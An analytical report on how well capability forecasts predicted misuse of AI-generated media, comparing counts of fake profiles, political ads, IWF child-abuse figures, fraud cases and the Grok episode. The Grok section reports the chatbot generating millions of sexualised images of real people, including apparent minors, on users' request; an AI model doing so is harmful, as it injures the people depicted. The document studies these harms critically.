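UTS (2026) compares the 90% claim with data from the company Graphite, which classified as AI-generated 14% of the articles ranked in Google search and 18% of those that the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity retrieved. These figures don't disprove the claim, because they cover only written articles and search engines tend to rank AI-generated ones lower. But a misuse forecast needs the share of material that people are likely to see, and these figures come closer to measuring that.

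*AI-generated disinformation touches a new record* (2025), from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), uses a narrower measure, the share of 1,722 fact-checking articles that involved AI-generated content. EDMO can count these articles, but the share depends on which stories fact-checkers choose to investigate.

### Whether more fakes mean more deception

Even an accurate count of fakes would matter little if misinformation is limited by people's willingness to believe it rather than by the supply of fakes. Hwang makes a version of this argument. People often share a false story because it fits what they already believe or shows which group they belong to, and a crude picture can serve both purposes. For example, a photograph shared as a picture of the US politician Ilhan Omar was taken in 1978, four years before she was born.

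The 2023 Slovak election is a more serious test. A pro-Russian candidate won after the release of a deepfake that appeared to reveal election fraud, and some people called it the first election swung by deepfakes. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) disputes that simple account and emphasises the conditions that had already made Slovak voters especially susceptible to pro-Russian disinformation. Those conditions might have produced the same result without the deepfake, in which case its realism made no difference, or they might have made the deepfake more effective. One election isn't enough evidence to separate these explanations.

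A related argument is that only the *marginal risk* of a new tool should count, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do with older ones. Suppose 1,000 scam attempts with stolen profile pictures deceive 10 people, and 1,000 attempts with generated faces deceive 12. The generator's marginal harm is the two additional victims. In ETCentric's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact*, Hwang reasons similarly that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which achieved a lot with cheap labour, probably had little to gain from small AI projects.

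Both arguments are strongest for political propaganda aimed at a large audience. They are weaker for fraud, because someone who hears a relative's cloned voice asking for money wasn't looking for a false story to believe, and because a scammer has no easy substitute for a convincing copy of a particular person's voice.

Capability trends are even weaker indicators of misuse for sexual deepfakes. As Brundage and colleagues noted, face-swapped pornographic videos first appeared in large numbers on Reddit forums that clearly labelled them as fictitious. The videos could humiliate the people they showed without deceiving anyone, so discrimination tests and the demand for misinformation are irrelevant to this kind of misuse. Access widened soon after, when a program called FakeApp let people without technical skills make such videos.

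A small advantage per attempt can also hide a large change in the number of attempts. Suppose a personalised scam takes $100 of labour and succeeds once in every 100 attempts, for a gain of $5,000. The average return is $50, so it isn't worth trying. If software cuts the cost to $1, the scam becomes profitable at the same success rate. Comparing success rates would show no marginal risk. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues predicted that cheaper attacks would bring in more attackers and less valuable targets.

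Others dismissed the danger because so little had happened. Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* describes their case but rejects their conclusion. Keir Giles, a Russia specialist, called deepfakes the "dog that never barked" and thought the public had heard so much about them that nobody would be fooled. That is hard to reconcile with the discrimination tests, whose participants knew that fakes were present and still missed many of them. Hwang expected platforms to push deepfakes onto sites with too few users to matter. That could limit propaganda, but a fraudster needs only one victim and can reach them by private message.

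### Automatic detectors

Hwang's forecast also depended on automatic detectors, programs that estimate whether an image, video or recording is generated. Developers train most detectors on labelled examples of real and generated media, then test them on more. Hwang noted that detectors often fail on media from generators absent from their training data. This is distribution shift, which also lowered the scores of ImageNet networks on unfamiliar photographs.

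A detector's benchmark score therefore depends on which generators the benchmark includes. Suppose a detector catches 95% of images from familiar generators but 60% from newer ones. If half the fakes in circulation come from newer generators, it catches 77.5% of all fakes in circulation, and if that share rises to 80%, it catches 67%. Its score on a benchmark with only familiar generators would be 95% in both cases.

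When fakes are rare, a detector's false alarms outnumber its correct warnings, as they do for human viewers. A detector might correctly classify about 95% of real images and 95% of generated ones. If a newsroom uses it on suspicious pictures, half of them generated, 95% of its warnings will be correct. If a platform uses it on a million uploads, 1% of them generated, only 16% of its warnings will be correct. The newsroom could reasonably investigate after a warning, but the platform would wrongly remove tens of thousands of real images if it automatically removed every image the detector flagged.

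Field experience has been less encouraging than Hwang's expectation that detection would keep crude fakes "largely at bay". Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* draws on the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. The article reports that detection still lagged in 2025 and that new multimodal models added to the older difficulties. The cases that reach the group are probably harder than average, because obvious fakes can be identified without an expert. They are therefore a poor basis for estimating overall accuracy, but they show fairly well how detection performs when a decision depends on the result.

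Hwang proposed a public "zoo" of deepfakes so that researchers could retrain detectors quickly when new kinds appeared. This would shorten the delay in detecting new fakes but not remove it. If collecting examples and retraining take a month, a fake released on the eve of an election will do its damage before the improved detector is ready. Detection may also receive less effort than synthesis. In 2019, Farid told Valley News that people working on video synthesis outnumbered those working on detection by 100 to 1, although this was a rough estimate and did not measure how well either side was doing.

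The UK government has since launched a framework for testing leading detectors against realistic cases of sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation. It plans to use the results to find gaps and set expectations for industry. To be useful for forecasting, the results would need to separate missed fakes from false alarms. The tests would also need to keep adding material from new generators, because scores on older material could rise each year even as detectors fell behind the newest fakes.

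Another approach is to prove that genuine media are genuine. Brundage and colleagues suggested certifying that a video came from a live broadcast, and Hwang describes work on cameras that attach a tamper-proof watermark to each photograph. A newspaper could then check a certified picture without recognising every kind of fake. But billions of genuine photographs carry no such mark, so a missing mark doesn't show that a photograph is fake. Certification also doesn't help someone depicted in a sexual deepfake that everyone already knows is fake. A detector helps that person only if a platform uses it to find and remove the copies.

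## Recorded misuse compared with the capability record

Nobody counts the misuse of generated media directly. Hotlines count reports from the public, police count complaints and seized files, researchers sample posts from a platform, and journalists and academics list the cases they notice. Most of these records depend on someone recognising the misuse and passing it on, so roughly

recorded cases = actual cases × share noticed × share reported

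If 10,000 cases of misuse occur in a year, and people notice 4% of them and report half of those, the record contains 200 cases. If publicity doubles the share people notice, the record contains 400, even though the misuse itself has not changed. Better fakes can lower the count because people notice fewer of them.

Counts of reports also can't usually be converted to rates, because few records of misuse include a denominator, such as the number of accounts on a platform or the number of images a hotline examined.

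### Generated profile pictures on Twitter

One of the few good rates for AI-generated faces comes from Twitter. For *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) collected 14,989,385 profile pictures from a random 1% of public tweets between 7 and 15 March 2023. The sample therefore covers only accounts that posted during that period and had set a picture.

Most generated faces in known fake accounts seemed to come from thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows a new StyleGAN face every time the page loads. The team built a detector for faces from that site:

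1. A program discarded pictures with no face or only a small one, which removed 57% of the sample.
2. A neural network scored the rest. The team had trained it on faces from the website and on real photographs, including the profile pictures of widely followed accounts. They first passed the website's faces through Twitter, because the platform's processing had defeated existing detectors.
3. The researchers inspected 1,000 high-scoring pictures by hand to choose a cut-off and estimate the error rates. It helped that StyleGAN puts the eyes and mouth in almost the same place every time.

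The detector flagged 7,723 accounts, or 0.052% of the sample. The researchers estimate that 1.4% of the flagged pictures were real and that the detector missed about 3% of the generated ones. Because generated pictures were so rare, the detector could flag only about one real picture in 60,000 without too many of its flags being wrong.

The true share was probably higher, because the detector was built to detect faces from one family of generators. The researchers couldn't classify 90 of the 1,000 pictures they inspected, and suspected some of these came from other kinds of model.

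| | Generated picture | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Median followers | 60 | 165 |
| Median tweets per day | 0.95 | 3.68 |
| Created in 2023 | 52% | 6% |
| Suspended nine months later | 52% | 5% |

The suspensions suggest that many of these accounts broke Twitter's rules, though some people may use a generated face for privacy. Ricker and colleagues found groups of the accounts promoting giveaways, cryptocurrency and pornography, and others posting about elections, vaccines and the war in Ukraine.

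The largest group had 1,579 accounts, a fifth of the total. They posted strings of unconnected English words with the same Chinese hashtag, and nearly all had exactly 106 followers. All but three dated from the same five days in February 2023. The researchers suspect that the accounts' links led to malicious websites, but the links had stopped working.

Without this network, 0.041% of accounts would have had generated pictures. The network alone raised that share by about a quarter in less than a week, with no change in the technology. The study covers only nine days, so it can't show a longer trend.

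### AI-made political ads in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, has counted US election ads made at least partly with AI. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) gives the project's figures for the 2024 cycle and for 2026 up to 11 October. The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms* gives the September figures, and NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) gives the total published after the election.

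| Period | Ads found | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 cycle | – | Under $50,000 |
| 2026, as reported in September | At least 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 2026, up to 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| 2026, as reported after the election | – | At least $187 million |

These totals are probably too low. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) explains that many ads don't disclose their use of AI, so the project's researchers rely on news coverage and on students trained to spot it. A more thorough search could explain some of the increase since 2024, but hardly a factor of more than 3,000.

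Spending is also a poor measure of deception because the totals include obvious satire, ads in which AI only enhanced the visuals, and ads labeled as AI. By October, 27% of the ads had such a label. One widely reported ad showed a Michigan Senate candidate and his allies plotting inside a Trojan horse. Others came closer to the deepfakes people had warned about. In Texas, a lifelike clip showed the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico writing in a Bible with crayons and saying things he had never said.

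Lower costs help explain the growth. The ad maker Fred Davis said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. But Republicans and their allies accounted for 88% of the spending up to October, even though both parties could use the same tools. Most of the gap must therefore come from how willing each side was to use them. The Wesleyan researchers suggest that Democrats' preference for regulating campaigns may play a part, but call this speculation.

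NHPR reports that many of the Republicans the ads supported lost, and quotes a Democratic strategist who thought the ads were often too absurd to persuade anyone. This is weak evidence about the ads' effect, because the candidates might have lost by more without them and nobody compared similar races with and without AI ads. The ads could also do harm without changing votes. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told AFP that the greater worry might be people coming to doubt everything, including real footage.

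About 30 US states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, though not all of these laws require a label. No general federal law requires one.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation's figures measure

Sexual deepfakes spread before political ones, beginning with the face-swapped videos on Reddit that the 2018 report described. The longest official series on sexual imagery covers only child sexual abuse material. It comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have websites remove it.

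The table combines figures from IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* and *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). It includes only material realistic enough for UK law to treat it like a photograph. The 2024 figure for still images assumes that all 13 videos met this standard.

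| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 42 | 193 | 491 |
| Still images | – | About 7,050 | 4,586 |
| Videos | – | 13 | 3,443 |
| Images and videos together | – | 7,063 | 8,029 |

Reports rose by 154% between 2024 and 2025, but the total number of items rose by only 14%, as the average fell from 37 items per report to 16. Still images fell by about a third, while videos increased 265-fold. Because a report can lead to one image or to hundreds, a few large collections can shift the yearly total.

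The number of still images then rose again. IWF (2026) reported finding more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) puts the number at 6,310. Image generators didn't get worse in 2025, so the dip that year must have another cause, perhaps a change in what people reported or which sites the analysts examined. A rise of similar size could have the same kind of cause.

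AI-generated images made up 1% of the 449,298 still images of child sexual abuse that the IWF recorded in 2025. But its analysts label an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggests it is, and they say the most convincing ones can be indistinguishable from photographs. Generated images used to look overly polished to them, but in 2025 many looked ordinary. As these images become more realistic, the IWF may count more of them as photographs, so its figures could understate both the number of AI-generated images and how fast that number is growing.

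Children's own reports to Report Remove, a British service that helps them block sexual images of themselves online, provide a separate measure. According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), the service received 397 reports in 2025 that included images the child believed someone had faked, and 420 in the first half of 2026. Children have been able to flag suspected fakes only since 2025, so part of the increase may come from more of them knowing about or using the option.

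### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in AI chatbot, for sexualised versions of people's photographs. Three groups estimated the scale:

- The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Its count covered nine days.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children in 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains that CCDH classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, and applied that 65% share to a total of 4.6 million.
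- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed over 20,000 images from an overlapping week. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of them, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

Sampling error can't explain the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million images. For a random sample of 20,000 images, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images in the total. The larger difference is in the definitions, since CCDH included men and children and counted swimwear as revealing clothing. If each image shows one person, the AI Forensics figures put women in minimal attire in about 43% of images, close to the share reported in The New York Times.

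These classifications also can't show whether the person pictured consented to the image. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* notes that Elon Musk, who owns X, reposted generated images of himself in a bikini. Such images would also count as sexualised, though they can hardly account for millions of images.

CCDH also estimated that Grok made a sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds on average, or about 23,000 in the 11 days. That is nearly three times the IWF's 2025 total for AI images and videos, but the two numbers measure different things. IWF analysts check each item against the legal definition of abuse material, while CCDH extrapolated from an AI-assisted classification that used a wider definition.

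Governments responded within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, and authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that Ofcom, the British regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users and then opened a formal investigation.

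Lawmakers have also begun to target the tools. The UK has moved to ban "nudification" software and has made it illegal to adapt an AI model to produce child abuse imagery. EU bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Fraud with generated voices and video

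Official complaint data are much less useful for fraud. They usually sort losses by type of scam, such as romance or investment fraud, and a victim who spoke to a thief by phone often can't tell whether the voice was cloned. A rise in total losses wouldn't show that generated media was responsible, because fraudsters may also be sending more ordinary messages or using more stolen data.

In February 2024, Hong Kong police described how an employee of the engineering company Arup had paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had at first suspected a scam, but the call removed those doubts. The realism of the fakes therefore seems to have mattered, whereas in many scams a plain email is enough. This single case shows that such a theft is possible, but not how often similar attempts succeed.

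### Face recognition by police and governments

Face recognition software can harm people both when it is wrong and when it is right. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a security camera image. The match was only a lead, but the police treated it as much stronger evidence. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face recognition result alone.

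Lawsuits and journalists have revealed several similar US cases, but there is no complete count of wrongful arrests or of the searches that led to them. Better accuracy might not reduce wrongful arrests if police also run more searches. For example, if 2% of 1,000 searches lead police to the wrong person, that is 20 people, but 0.5% of 10,000 searches is 50.

Chinese authorities have used face recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. This is a different kind of harm because it doesn't depend on mistakes, and greater accuracy makes it worse. A falling error rate on NIST's tests could therefore reduce the danger to someone like Williams while increasing it for a Uyghur under surveillance.

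### Which came first: realism, access or misuse?

For generated media, the dates give some idea of whether misuse rose because the fakes became realistic, the tools became easy to use, or more people wanted to use them.

| Misuse | Hard to tell from real | Easy tools | Recorded misuse rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake profile pictures | Small faces by 2019 | February 2019 | Late 2019 |
| Sexual face-swap videos | Not necessary | Early 2018 | Shortly before the easy tools |
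| Sexualised images on X | Not necessary | Late December 2025 | Within days |
| AI videos of child abuse | No controlled test, but the IWF saw a large improvement in 2024 | Unclear | 2025 |
| AI political ads | Varies widely between ads | By 2026 | 2026 |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Short recordings by 2024 | Unclear | No reliable series |

Profile pictures best fit the explanation that misuse follows access to the tools. The website with generated faces opened in February 2019. Late that year, Facebook removed a network of over 900 accounts, pages and groups that had spent more than $9 million on ads promoting Donald Trump. The network used generated profile pictures, possibly from that site. The faces had to be convincing at a small size, but fraudsters could already steal real photographs. Ricker and colleagues explain that generated faces likely appeal to fraudsters because a reverse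 image search won't find an original owner. Still, StyleGAN both made the faces realistic and generated them for the website, so the dates can't fully separate the effect of access from that of realism.

**Sexual deepfakes of adults** fit an explanation based first on demand and second on access. People were making and sharing face-swapped videos before an easy program existed, and those videos didn't have to deceive anyone. Grok shows the effect of access even more clearly. Image generators had been producing realistic people for years, and nudification apps already existed. X added a way to make such pictures by replying to someone's post, on a network with a huge audience. The New York Times reports that the resulting burst of images exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. Imitation probably also increased demand, since every public request showed other users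 what they could ask for.

The IWF's count of AI videos of child abuse rose from 13 to 3,443 in a year, which is probably too large an increase for demand alone to explain. The rise followed a year in which the IWF said generated video had become much more realistic. But the models also became easier to use, and the IWF's figures can't show how much each change contributed or how many people made the videos.

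The use of AI in political ads is consistent with a combination of falling costs and demand. Generated faces and short voice recordings could already fool people by 2024, yet the Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in that year's election cycle. Realistic images and audio clearly weren't enough to make such ads common. Video improved between the two elections, but production also became cheaper, and campaigns may have become less afraid of a backlash. The gap between the parties is the best evidence for demand, because both had access to the same technology in the same year.

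For fraud, the record is too poor to choose between the three explanations. The Arup case came around the time short voice clones became hard to recognise, but police and journalists were also paying more attention to deepfakes by then, so earlier cases may have gone unrecorded.

A new model often brings better quality, lower prices and wider access in the same month, along with news coverage that makes people more likely to report misuse. Yearly totals of reported misuse can't separate these effects. Comparing places where access changed at different times would be more informative. For example, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok before other countries did, so comparing reports of sexualised images from each country before and after the block could show how much access mattered, if few users got around the block.
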